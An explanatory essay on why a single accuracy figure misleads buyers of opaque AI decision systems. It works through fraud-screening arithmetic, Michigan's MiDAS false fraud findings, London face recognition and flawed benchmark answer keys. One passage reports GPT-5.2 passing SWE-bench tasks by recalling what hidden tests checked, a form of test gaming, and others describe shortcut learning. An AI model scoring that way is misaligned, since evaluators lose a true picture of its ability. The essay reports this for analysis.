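# Why a 97 percent accuracy figure may not reassure users of an opaque AI decision system

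## What an accuracy figure reports and what makes a model opaque

Organisations use AI decision systems to review loan applications, assign hospital beds, and screen job candidates or welfare claims. Suppliers usually sum up the quality of such a system in one number, its accuracy. This is the share of test cases in which the system's output matches the answer the testers take as correct. The remaining share is the error rate, so 97 percent accuracy means a 3 percent error rate.

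Many of these systems are also opaque. The Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) describes this "black box" problem in everyday terms as one where people can see what goes in and what comes out, but not what happens in between. People who rely on such a model cannot tell from its workings why or where it goes wrong, so a buyer can have an excellent accuracy figure without knowing which people the system will misjudge.

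Most systems of this kind learn from labelled data, a method called supervised learning. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes each training example as an input paired with a known output, the label, and training as building a mapping from inputs to labels that the model can then apply to new inputs. Developers keep some labelled cases out of training to use as a test set. Testers run the model on every case in the test set and score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The accuracy is the mean of those scores.

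Suppose a benefits office wants to screen claims for fraud. Its supplier tested a model on 10,000 claims with known answers, of which 200 were fraudulent. The model got 300 of the 10,000 wrong, for an accuracy of 97 percent. The office handles 200,000 claims a year. If those claims resemble the test set, it should expect 0.03 × 200,000 = 6,000 wrong decisions a year, or about two dozen every working day. In some cases the model will flag an honest claim, and in others it will miss a fraudulent one, and these errors have very different consequences.

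The National Academies committee says medical models lose accuracy in clinics because inputs are noisy and real cases differ from the training data. Both problems can also occur in a benefits office.

An accuracy of 97 percent can be very good for one job and unacceptable for another. The same National Academies report gives 97.0 percent, a figure from a 2019 paper, as the best accuracy of a vision algorithm on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled images. It compares this with the error rate that engineers commonly require of safety-critical systems, one in a billion. The algorithm's 3 percent error rate is 30 million times higher. Nobody holds a benefits office to the standard of an aircraft, and no human caseworker would meet it.

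### How often, and on which cases

The manager of the office wants to know how often the model will be wrong, because that determines the number of appeals and the budget for handling them. Accuracy helps with that, but it does very little for a caseworker who wants to know whether the model is wrong about the one claim open on the screen. The figure is a mean, so it doesn't show which cases the model got wrong. The 300 zeros that mark errors could fall anywhere among the 10,000 places, and the result would still be 0.97.

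Some of those arrangements are much worse than others. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 test claimants have irregular income, such as from seasonal work. One model might be wrong about 3 percent of each group, which means 15 irregular earners and 285 others. Another might be right about every regular earner and wrong about 300 of the 500 irregular ones. Both models are 97 percent accurate, but the second is wrong about 60 percent of irregular earners, which is worse than a coin toss.

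Let *r(x)* be the error rate among claims with features *x*. The overall error rate is the average of *r(x)* over all claims, so common kinds of claim count for more. The supplier measured that average, but the caseworker needs *r(x)* for the claim on the screen.

An average error rate of 3 percent limits how many claims the model can handle badly. At most 6 percent of claims can have an error rate of one half or more, because a larger share would by itself push the average above 3 percent. For the office, that means the model does no better than a coin toss on at most 12,000 claims a year. The accuracy figure is therefore informative, but the office cannot tell from it which claims those are, or whether there are any.

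Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the National Academies committee, says in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) that machine learning researchers have generally focused on average-case accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case, especially where the danger is high. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, say that average benchmark accuracy measures only a system's capability. A claim that the system is reliable needs a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions, and evidence. The benefits office has some evidence, but it still has to ask what the supplier counted as a failure and which kinds of claims and claimants the 97 percent is supposed to hold for.

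### Where the opacity comes from

A supplier could clear up part of this by sharing its test errors. To count 300 errors, somebody had to compare 10,000 outputs with the correct answers, so somebody has, or had, a list of the 300 claims the model got wrong. The office can ask for it. The list won't identify next year's 6,000 errors, but it is the best available clue to them. If a supplier withholds it, the reason is not that machine learning is hard to understand.

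It therefore helps to ask where the opacity comes from. Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources in 2016, and *Data over dialogue* (2025), a paper on AI in medicine, describes them.

One cause of opacity is secrecy, when the developer restricts access to the training data, the test data or other parts of the system. COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates for American courts how likely a defendant is to reoffend, is opaque only for this reason. According to Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, any reviewer with statistical training could assess its reasoning if given access, and the barrier is trade-secret protection. A court order or a contract clause could remove that barrier.

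A model can also be opaque because the user lacks the technical skills to understand it, even when all its details are disclosed. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) suggests better education in computational thinking, and independent experts to advise the people affected by the decisions. For a benefits office, this may mean hiring a statistician for a month.

Burrell's remaining source of opacity is the scale and form of learned models. She describes a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over a great many dimensions and the way people reason, so even an expert with full access can fail to understand a model. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) says that opacity depends on the user as well as the system, but adds that people competent to understand a machine in principle may fail in practice because it has too many connections and weights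 to go through.

*Deep opacity and AI* (2025) divides opacity differently, into a "shallow" kind that comes from power structures, a "standard" kind that comes from the method of processing, and a "deep" kind that concerns the informational content of the data and how it holds up against new methods or additional data. Burrell's list is more useful to a buyer because each source of opacity on it calls for a different response. The office may well face all of them at once: a supplier who won't share the model, staff who couldn't read it, and a model that even the supplier's own engineers can't read.

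How much weight does the problem of scale deserve? Two law professors think that it gets too much. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, call the importance of technical opacity "often overstated" and concentrate on deliberate opacity, which decision-makers defend by appeal to trade secrets or to the fear that applicants will game the system. They argue that an organisation can publish its error rates, and the pattern of errors across groups, without running into either difficulty. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* makes a similar case about government contracts: vendors who resist disclosing how errors are distributed prevent anyone from detecting flaws that harm the public. (Cofone works at that institute, so these are not two independent opinions.)

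They seem right about the 300. Nothing about neural networks forces a supplier to withhold a breakdown of its own test results. But a breakdown covers only the test cases, sorted into groups that somebody thought to count. If the model also fails on a kind of claim that nobody thought of, the supplier may know no more about that failure than the office does, and so have nothing to disclose.

### Why errors in a learned model are hard to locate

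Before the AI system, the office might have used ordinary software that compared a claimant's declared yearly income with an estimate from their latest payslip, and flagged any claim where the two differed by more than 5 percent. The program would multiply the payslip by 12, which works for people paid monthly. But people paid every four weeks get 13 payslips a year, so the program would estimate their income almost 8 percent too low and flag everyone in this group who had declared it correctly.

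This is a bad bug, but a programmer who reads the faulty line can tell exactly which inputs it affects, namely claimants on four-weekly pay. Without needing a test set, the office can pull their files from the database the same afternoon, reverse the flags and correct the line. Older AI could be inspected in this way too. Pan and colleagues note that expert systems reasoned with explicit rules that people could inspect.

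Nobody writes the rule that a learned model follows. A conventional component has a written specification of what it should do, but the National Academies report describes the specification of a learned component as a set of training examples. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the total error over those examples. A small group of unusual claims adds little to that total, so the model can handle the group badly even when the total error is low. The report criticizes current methods for relying on statistical assumptions that discount rare events.

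Suppose a claim enters the model as 40 numbers, such as income, household size and pay interval. If the model is a small neural network with two layers of 200 units between those numbers and the final fraud score, it has 40 × 200 + 200 × 200 + 200 = 48,200 weights. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function to the next layer. If the final score exceeds a threshold, the model flags the claim to the office. The model uses the same weights for every claimant, including the one on four-weekly pay.

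Suppose this network also makes errors on claims involving four-weekly pay. The errors come from how thousands of multiplications combine, so no single line of code is at fault, and an engineer who changes one weight to fix these claims will shift the scores of others. A definite set of claims gets scores on the wrong side of the threshold, but no part of the model describes that set in terms that a person could look up in a database. Disclosing all 48,200 weights would end the secrecy but do little to help the office understand the errors.

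That leaves two ways to find the faulty region. One is to try inputs whose right answers are known, and the other is to study the model's internals and try to work out what the weights do together. Trying inputs is dependable but slow. Even if all 40 fields were yes-or-no questions, they would allow about 1.1 trillion different claims, and a test set of 10,000 would cover at most one in 110 million. Real claims bunch together in a tiny part of that space, and the test set bunches in the same places, so these figures exaggerate the difficulty. The concern is the thinly covered parts, where a claimant with an unusual combination of circumstances may have no close match among the 10,000.

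Opaque models differ from ordinary code in degree. A long conventional program can contain a bug for years before anybody notices, and even a readable rule can be wrong in ways that reading it won't reveal. Anyone can see whom the rule "flag every claimant who moved house twice this year" will flag, but finding out which of those people are honest takes an investigation. In the payslip example, the programmer could tell whether the rule was right only because everybody knows how many weeks there are in a year.

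### A known rate and an unknown risk

This suggests that opacity turns a small, known error rate into an unknown risk for each person, though this still needs testing. The office knows that the system gets 3 percent of cases wrong overall, but it can't tell a seasonal worker who files a claim whether the rate for people like her is zero or 60 percent.

"Risk" is a slightly odd word here. A fixed model always gives the same output for the same claim, and that output is either right or wrong. The uncertainty lies with the people who use the model. If they could read its faults as the programmer read the payslip line, they would know whom it misjudges and could send those claims to a caseworker. The argument therefore depends on whether the 3 percent is really known, and whether the office can narrow down which claims the model gets wrong without being able to read it.

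The opposing view is that measured performance is enough. Suppose the office's human caseworkers make 10,000 mistakes a year on the same 200,000 claims. Switching to the model would then mean 4,000 fewer wrong decisions, and people spared a wrong decision have no obvious reason to care whether anyone can interpret the model's weights. If the office wants to know more, it can take further measurements, including separate error rates for different groups.

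Medicine offers some support for this. Rost reports that by early 2025 more than 1,250 medical devices with AI had marketing authorisation in the United States, 76 percent of them in radiology, and that most are narrow systems whose performance the regulator's reviewers can still assess. But Rost also says these approvals are justified because most of the devices use fixed algorithms whose decision logic reviewers can examine. If that is right, the regulator is not relying on scores alone, and the approvals only partly support relying on measurement.

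## Breaking the 97 percent into kinds of error and their costs

Someone willing to rely on measured performance can still ask for more than one number. Suppose the office gets the supplier's list of 300 errors and finds 240 false positives (honest claims the model flagged) and 60 false negatives (frauds it passed). All the test results then fit into a table with four cells.

| | Model flags the claim | Model passes the claim | Total |
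|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Honest claims | 240 | 9,560 | 9,800 |
| Total | 380 | 9,620 | 10,000 |

In the top row, the model caught 140 of 200 frauds, a sensitivity of 70 percent. In the second row, it passed 9,560 of 9,800 honest claims, a specificity of 97.6 percent. A caseworker holding a flagged claim needs the first column, where only 140 of the 380 flagged claims were fraudulent. The precision is therefore 37 percent, and about five of every eight flagged claims are honest.

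A rule that passes every claim would be wrong about the 200 frauds and right about all the other claims, so its accuracy would be 98 percent. That is one percentage point higher than the model's, even though the rule detects no fraud. Statisticians call this the accuracy paradox, and it arises whenever the thing a system looks for is so rare that "no" is nearly always the right answer.

### What a flag is worth when fraud is rare

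Precision depends on the base rate, the share of all claims that are fraudulent. Bayes' formula gives the connection:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The top of the fraction is the share of all claims that are fraudulent and flagged. The bottom is that share plus the share that are honest and flagged. For the office, this comes to 0.014 ÷ (0.014 + 0.024), or 37 percent.

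Suppose another office uses the same model, with the same sensitivity and specificity, in a programme where 20 percent of claims are fraudulent. Of 10,000 claims, 2,000 are fraudulent and the model catches 1,400 of them. It also flags about 196 of the 8,000 honest claimants. Precision rises to 88 percent, but accuracy falls to 92 percent because there are many more frauds for the model to miss. A buyer who compared the two offices by accuracy would think the flags were less trustworthy in the second office, when they are much more trustworthy.

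The model flags 70 percent of fraudulent claims and 2.4 percent of honest ones, so a flag multiplies the odds of fraud by about 29. If 2 percent of all claims are fraudulent, a flag raises the odds from 1:49 to about 29:49, and the claim is still more likely to be honest than fraudulent. If 20 percent are fraudulent, a flag raises the odds from 1:4 to about 29:4.

A supplier who quotes precision should therefore say what share of the test claims were fraudulent, and the office should recalculate precision using its own share. The result is still only an approximation, because people who cheat a programme where fraud is common may use different methods, and then sensitivity won't stay at 70 percent.

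### Weighing a false accusation against a missed fraud

Adding 240 false accusations and 60 missed frauds to get 300 errors treats the two mistakes as equally bad. If a missed fraud instead counts as 1 unit of harm and a false accusation as *k* units, the model's expected harm per 10,000 claims is 240*k* + 60.

Suppose a second supplier offers a model that wrongly flags 150 people and misses 150 frauds. It also makes 300 errors, so it is also 97 percent accurate.

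| | Honest claimants flagged | Frauds missed | Accuracy | Harm if *k* = 1/5 | Harm if *k* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 240 | 60 | 97% | 108 | 1,260 |
| Second model | 150 | 150 | 97% | 180 | 900 |
| Pass everyone | 0 | 200 | 98% | 200 | 200 |

A *k* of one fifth might suit an office where a flag only means that a caseworker rereads the claim before paying it. The first model is then better. A *k* of five might suit an office where a flag stops the payments and starts debt collection. There the second model does less harm, even though both models have the same accuracy.

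At *k* = 5, though, the office shouldn't buy either model. Compared with passing everyone, the first model catches 140 frauds but makes 240 false accusations, so it is worth using only if *k* is below 140 ÷ 240, or about 0.58. Testing the model can't determine *k*, because somebody has to decide how to weigh the public money lost to a missed fraud against the harm a false accusation does to a claimant. But the office can lower *k* without changing the model by treating flagged claimants more gently.

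### MiDAS in Michigan, 2013 to 2015

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency did the opposite in October 2013, when it launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which could take a case from first suspicion to seized wages without a person deciding anything. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, calls the software "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed "logic trees", rules that the agency had written itself, so unreadable model weights cannot explain what happened.

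As the court describes it, MiDAS looked for discrepancies between the wages employers had reported and the benefits people had claimed, and sent the claimant a questionnaire when it found one. Anyone who failed to answer within 10 days online, or 14 days on paper, received a finding of intentional fraud by default. People who did answer could get the same finding by ticking certain multiple-choice options, even if they also indicated that they hadn't meant to give false information. The software could not determine intent. It then demanded repayment plus a penalty of two to four times the overpayment. If the claimant didn't appeal within 30 days and didn't pay, MiDAS intercepted tax refunds, and after that the agency garnished wages.

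Some of the discrepancies came from how the agency calculated weekly earnings. It often had only quarterly wages, which it spread evenly over the quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks, lost the job and then claimed benefits would appear to be earning $500 a week for all 13 weeks. Other errors came from missing records. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprint of a 2017 Detroit Free Press investigation, quotes a judge who reversed one finding because the claimant had faxed a form and MiDAS could not read scanned documents.

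The agency later reviewed its own findings, at first with the U.S. Department of Labor. Reviewers asked whether the agency had overpaid the claimant and, if so, whether the claimant had tried to commit fraud. In the first batch, they rejected 20,965 of 22,427 findings, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). Most accounts of MiDAS repeat the resulting 93 percent error rate, which applies to cases the computer had decided alone, according to the Associated Press (2017).

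The final result is somewhat lower. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. The computer alone had settled 40,195 of them, and reviewers reversed 85 percent of those. An investigator had handled the other 22,589 after the computer started the case, and reviewers reversed 44 percent. Together that makes about 44,000 reversals, or 70 percent. (The total had grown since December 2016, when Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) put the number of flagged cases at 53,633.)

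The agency says that in most reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud. MiDAS was therefore right far more often about whether people were overpaid than about whether they had committed fraud, but it imposed the penalty for fraud. Some reversals also reflect a lack of proof. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72 percent of the reversals in one batch of cases with some staff involvement to the averaging of quarterly wages. Reviewers threw out those findings unless an employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and many employers didn't.

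Reviewers looked only at people the system had accused, so the 85 percent is the share of those accusations that were wrong, not an error rate as a supplier would use the term. Precision was therefore about 15 percent for the computer-only cases. Accuracy could still have looked excellent. If MiDAS had screened 1.14 million claims and made no other mistakes, its about 34,000 false findings would have left it 97 percent accurate.

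The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) recounts how a false finding affected Grant Bauserman. In December 2014 he received a notice that he owed $19,910. He protested on time, but the agency still took his tax refund the following June. In September 2015 it declared its finding void and accepted that he had been eligible all along, and it later returned the money. Others fared worse, and *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes foreclosures, repossessed cars and bankruptcies.

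One possible value for *k* comes from the penalty rule. A missed fraud of $1,000 costs the state $1,000. An eligible person wrongly told to repay $1,000 with a fourfold penalty is billed $5,000, so *k* would be 5, not counting further losses such as a house. In many cases, however, the agency never collected the penalty. In the review's figures for May 2017, only 13 percent of reversed cases led to a refund.

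The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015. The same court's later opinion in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* says the director gave the order because staff had told her the system found fraud too often. In November the Department of Labor formally found the practice had broken federal rules. Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies, and by August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million.

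In 2022 the state's supreme court allowed the people affected to seek damages, and the state agreed to pay a further $20 million. A judge gave the settlement final approval on January 29, 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). About 3,200 people share the money, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024). The number is small partly because the class includes only people from whom the state first collected money on or after March 9, 2015 (State of Michigan, *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud*, 2022).

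The bad payslip rule in the previous example took an afternoon to fix once a programmer had read it. But readable rules aren't always fixed quickly. Michigan could also read its rules, yet it ran them for 22 months.

### Face recognition in London

A system can work well even when the base rate is low. London's Metropolitan Police uses live facial recognition to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) attributes 962 arrests to the system between September 2024 and September 2025. The cameras scanned more than three million faces over the same period, and BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* gives the force's false alert rate as 0.0003 percent, or ten alerts.

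At 97 percent accuracy this system would be useless. If it wrongly flagged 3 percent of three million people, officers would have 90,000 false alerts to deal with. Only about one face in 3,000 led to an arrest. If the arrests are a fair guide to how many wanted people walked past, a camera that never raised an alert would be about 99.97 percent accurate. The system works despite this low base rate because it wrongly flags only one face in 300,000. If each arrest followed from a separate correct alert, its precision is at least 99 percent.

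The false alerts also did less harm than Michigan's, and none led to an arrest. Officers left four of the ten people alone and spoke briefly to the other six, according to Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*. Eight of the ten alerts involved Black people, though the force says the sample is too small to show a real imbalance. A more recent Metropolitan Police statement, *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, reports 12 false alerts in a year, again from more than three million faces.

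These are the force's own numbers, and they do not include how many wanted people the cameras missed, which cannot be worked out from the false alert rate. An alert also counts as correct if the face matches someone on the list, even if that person is not wanted for arrest. Big Brother Watch (2025), a civil liberties group that opposes the technology, points out that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest.

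### The people whom the system replaces

A precision of 37 percent sounds terrible, but the fair comparison is with whatever the office would otherwise use on the same claims, since caseworkers also make false accusations.

The caseworkers in the earlier example make 10,000 mistakes a year on 200,000 claims, while the model makes 6,000. Only 4,000 of those claims are fraudulent, so the caseworkers can miss at most 4,000 frauds, and at least 6,000 of their mistakes must be false accusations. The model makes 4,800 false accusations. This is a strong argument that someone who cares mainly about false accusations should prefer the model, despite its low precision.

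The case for the model gets weaker as the gap in total errors narrows. Suppose the caseworkers make 7,000 mistakes, of which 3,200 are false accusations and 3,800 are missed frauds. The model still makes fewer errors overall, but it accuses 1,600 more honest people. If a false accusation does five times as much harm as a missed fraud (*k* = 5), the caseworkers' errors cause 19,800 units of harm and the model's cause 25,200. If *k* is one fifth, the model's errors cause much less harm, 2,160 units compared with 4,440.

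Something like this shift may have happened in Michigan. The district court quotes a consultant, CSG Government Solutions, advising the agency to reverse a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination" because they thought it too punitive. Carr reports that state auditors had earlier faulted the agency for possibly overlooking millions of dollars in overpayments. The staff seem to have erred towards missing fraud, and the agency replaced their judgment with rules that erred heavily the other way. (CSG had also advised that an examiner should review the system's decisions, and the agency ignored this for the cases it automated.)

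Comparing caseworkers and software on different claims can mislead. Michigan's figures of 85 and 44 percent do not prove that an investigator halves the errors, because the two groups held different cases and, as the court notes, staff could decide cases using the same logic trees as the software. Appeals are no better a measure, because people who appeal are more likely than most to have a good case. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016) reports that judges upheld only 8 percent of the fraud findings they heard and 21 percent of the agency's other decisions. To compare fairly, the office would give caseworkers and the model the same random sample of claims, without showing either the other's answers, and then investigate every claim in the sample.

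### Many people once, or the same people many times

Two systems can match in every cell of the table and still spread their errors differently across people. Suppose 9,800 honest people each apply to five offices, and each office wrongly flags 240 of them (2.4 percent), for a total of 1,200 false flags. If the offices use separate models whose errors are independent, about 1,087 people get one false flag and 56 get more than one. If all five offices use the same model and feed it the same information, the same 240 people get five false flags each.

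Five flags do more harm when they all fall on one family than when they are spread across five, because a family that loses only one benefit can often live on the others for a while. The shared model's errors are easier to put right, since a single correction repairs all five offices and 240 people are easier to find and compensate than 1,143. But someone has to notice the error first, and five refusals that look like separate judgments may instead make the claimant seem guiltier.

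The same thing can happen within one office over time. If a seasonal worker's income pattern leads to a model error, the same pattern will probably lead to the same error next year, whereas a different caseworker might judge the claim differently. In Michigan, the 62,784 reviewed findings were against at most 49,910 people, so at least 12,874 findings were a second or later one against the same person. Kristen Mendyk, a plaintiff in the federal case, received three within about ten weeks.

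The office can check its own records for repeated mistakes about the same people. If the model's mistakes were independent from year to year, about one in 41 of the honest claimants it flagged last year would be falsely flagged again this year. If the rate is one in two, the office has found a group of people whom the model keeps getting wrong.

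## Checking the test that produced the figure

These calculations assume that the supplier's test results are right. To check that, the office can ask who decided the correct answers, how the supplier chose the test claims, whether any of them were in the model's training data, and whether next year's claims will resemble them. A problem with any of these could mean that the true error rate is well above or below 3 percent.

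### Who wrote the answer key

A test set needs an answer key, and for fraud the supplier probably took it from old case files. A claim counts as fraudulent if a caseworker investigated it and found fraud. Every other claim counts as honest, including those nobody investigated. Suppose 98 of the 9,800 "honest" test claims were really frauds that nobody had caught, and the model flagged 60 of them. The supplier would have counted those 60 as false accusations. With a correct key, 200 of the 380 flagged claims would be frauds, so precision would be 53 percent instead of 37. Accuracy would rise only from 97 to 97.2 percent.

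An answer key can also be wrong in the opposite direction. Reviewers later rejected 85 percent of Michigan's computer-only fraud findings. If a supplier had used those findings as the fraud cases in its test, a model that reproduced all of them would have got a perfect score.

Answer keys contain errors even in tests with much simpler questions. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. Checking millions of labels by hand would have cost too much, so they trained a model on each set and used an algorithm to flag the examples where the model's predictions most strongly contradicted the given label. They showed flagged examples to five crowd workers each and counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. On average,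 the workers confirmed 51 percent of the flags.

On average, at least 3.3 percent of the labels were wrong. The rate ranged from 0.15 percent in a set of handwritten digits to about 10 percent in a collection of quick sketches. In ImageNet, the benchmark behind the 97.0 percent figure that the National Academies committee quoted, it was at least 5.8 percent, nearly twice the best algorithm's error rate.

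These errors can persist in later test sets. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) traced some wrong labels in language model benchmarks to older datasets. The makers of the newer benchmarks had copied the labels unchanged.

### What 3 percent means when the key is wrong as often

Suppose 300 of the 10,000 answers in the office's key are wrong. A claim is either fraudulent or honest, so if the key and the model are both wrong about it, they agree. The supplier then scores the model as right. It counts an error only when just one of the two is wrong.

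Let *b* be the number of claims where the key is wrong and the model is right. The supplier's 300 errors are made up of those *b* claims and 300 − *b* real mistakes. The key's other 300 − *b* wrong answers are claims where the model is wrong too, and the supplier missed all of those. Therefore:

true errors = (300 − *b*) + (300 − *b*) = 600 − 2*b*

Since *b* can be anything from 0 to 300, the model may have made between 0 and 600 errors. A model with a measured accuracy of 97 percent could therefore have a true error rate anywhere from 0 to 6 percent.

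What a 97 percent score shows depends on whether the model and the answer key tend to make the same mistakes. If the key is wrong in about 3 percent of cases and the model's mistakes are unrelated to the key's, the model must be almost perfect, because a perfect model would score about 97 percent and a worse one would score less. But a fraud model usually learns from decisions by the same caseworkers whose files supplied the key. If they often mistook a seasonal worker's irregular income for concealed earnings, the model will have learned to do the same, and the test will have counted those mistakes as correct.

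Northcutt and colleagues compared image recognition models on mislabelled examples. Larger models matched the wrong labels more often than smaller models did, and they did worse once the researchers had corrected the labels. The corrections didn't change the models' overall ranking, but they would have if a somewhat higher share of the labels had been wrong.

Part of a 3 percent error rate can come from faults in the test itself, such as wrong answers in the key. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned up parts of 15 popular benchmarks. They gave each question to several language models, inspected every question that at least one model got wrong, and corrected or removed the bad ones. On 300 questions from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, the models averaged 10.1 errors, which is an accuracy of just under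 97 percent. On the 274 questions left after cleaning, they averaged 5.2. So about half of the apparent errors came from faults in the benchmark, and the rest were real.

The models date from January 2025 and newer ones are much better, but the real errors are still instructive. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was asked how many six-seat buses would carry 4,422 students. It correctly got 737, then rounded up to 738 because the number of buses had to be whole, though 737 already was. It made this mistake on 20 percent of similar problems whose answer was a prime number. Anyone who had blamed the last few percent of wrong answers on bad labels would have missed it.

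### Checking the answers that nobody disputes

Vendrow and colleagues looked only at questions that some model had got wrong, and the algorithm that Northcutt and colleagues used also looks for labels that conflict with a model's predictions. This is an efficient way to find wrong labels, but it biases the correction in the model's favor, which matters to a buyer. If the office rechecks only the 300 claims where the model and the key disagree, it will find the errors in the key that lowered the model's score but none that raised it, so the corrected accuracy can only go up.

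The office should therefore also draw, say, 300 claims at random from the 9,700 where the model and the key agree, and investigate them properly. Each shared mistake in that sample stands for about 32 in the full test set, so three would suggest about 97 further errors, though an estimate based on only three mistakes is very imprecise. Land and Bikel give some reason for this check, since 3 percent of the test items that their method had not flagged were still mislabelled or had no clear answer.

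The office should also not assume that a disputed answer in the key is wrong. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes an audit of cybersecurity questions on which language models tended to favour a different answer from the key's. An AI checker with access to authoritative sources reviewed 998 of them and found that the key was right in 65 percent of cases and wrong in 24 percent, while most of the rest were uncertain. A supplier who blames the key for errors should have to show that it is wrong for each disputed answer.

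### Tests of agents and of code

Answer keys get harder to write when a task has many steps. τ-bench tests AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. Each agent acts as a customer service worker who must follow a company's rules while dealing with a simulated customer. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) found answers in the key that broke those rules. In one airline task, the policy allowed compensation for a delayed flight only after the agent had changed or cancelled the booking. The customer wanted neither, so the agent should have paid nothing. But the key required a $150 certificate, so an agent that followed the policy would fail the task.

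*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the audit found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. The researchers used only the other 26 in their own study, and accuracy was significantly higher on these than on the full set. The agents' stated confidence also matched their results better, because an agent that confidently solves a task but is marked wrong because of a faulty answer key looks overconfident.

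Programming tests have a similar problem. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software faults, each with automatic tests that decide whether a model's repair works. Three experts reviewed every problem before the benchmark came out in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 problems, each reviewed by at least six engineers. The audit found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 percent). Some tests required a particular function name that the task description never mentioned, so a working repair that used another name would fail. Others checked for features missing from the task description.

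The 59.4 percent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently. But even if the other 362 problems are all sound, 16.4 percent of the benchmark is flawed. A model that solved every sound problem and no flawed one would score 83.6 percent, and the best score at the time was 80.9 percent.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It then audited that benchmark, estimated that about 30 percent of its 731 tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Some of the faults favoured the models. In 9.4 percent of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. If this many mistakes can remain after several rounds of expert review, a supplier that copied its answer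 key from old case files in one pass has probably left some too.

### How the supplier chose the claims

Even if every answer in the key is correct, the 10,000 test claims can represent the office's 200,000 only if the supplier drew them at random from similar claims. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe a test on randomly held-out cases as a kind of contract that covers only the model's average performance on future cases from the same source.

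A common flaw in accuracy tests is leaving out the difficult cases. Suppose the supplier started with 10,500 claims and dropped 500 because its reviewers couldn't agree whether they were fraudulent. If the model would have been wrong about 40 percent of those, including them would have added 200 errors to the 300 it made on the other 10,000 claims, lowering its accuracy from 97 percent to 95.2 percent.

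The supplier may not have meant to cheat. Vendrow and colleagues also removed ambiguous questions, including 352 of 600 questions about images. This was sensible for their purpose because they wanted every remaining error to be the model's fault. But the office still has to have its ambiguous claims decided, and if it buys the model, it will be using the model to decide them.

### Whether the model had seen the answers

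Leakage occurs when test cases, or information about their answers, get into the training data. The model can then score well from memory. SWE-bench Verified is vulnerable to leakage because its problems come from public software projects, which AI developers also use for training. OpenAI had its GPT-5 model question three newer models, including one each from Anthropic and Google, to see what they could recall. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task's wording.

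GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required an "edit_only" parameter that the task description didn't specify. According to the model's written reasoning, the parameter had probably been added in a particular version of the software, and hidden tests would check for it.

Benefit claims aren't public, so leakage at the office would have a more ordinary source, such as renewals. A random split can put a person's 2024 claim in the training data and their 2025 renewal in the test set. Suppose the test set includes 2,000 such renewals and the model gets all of them right. All 300 errors then fall on the other 8,000 claims, an error rate of 3.75 percent. If renewals are equally common in real use, the 97 percent may still hold as an average, but it overstates the model's accuracy for new applicants. The simplest remedy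 is to test the model on claims filed after its training ended and report results for new applicants separately.

### Equal scores from different cues

A model can also do well on unseen test cases for a bad reason. D'Amour and colleagues describe a model for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on surgical ink, the kind of cue researchers call a shortcut. Doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous, so the ink was a good sign of cancer in the training images, and would have been in test images from the same clinics. But the model is meant to help make the diagnosis, before anyone has drawn on the patient's skin.

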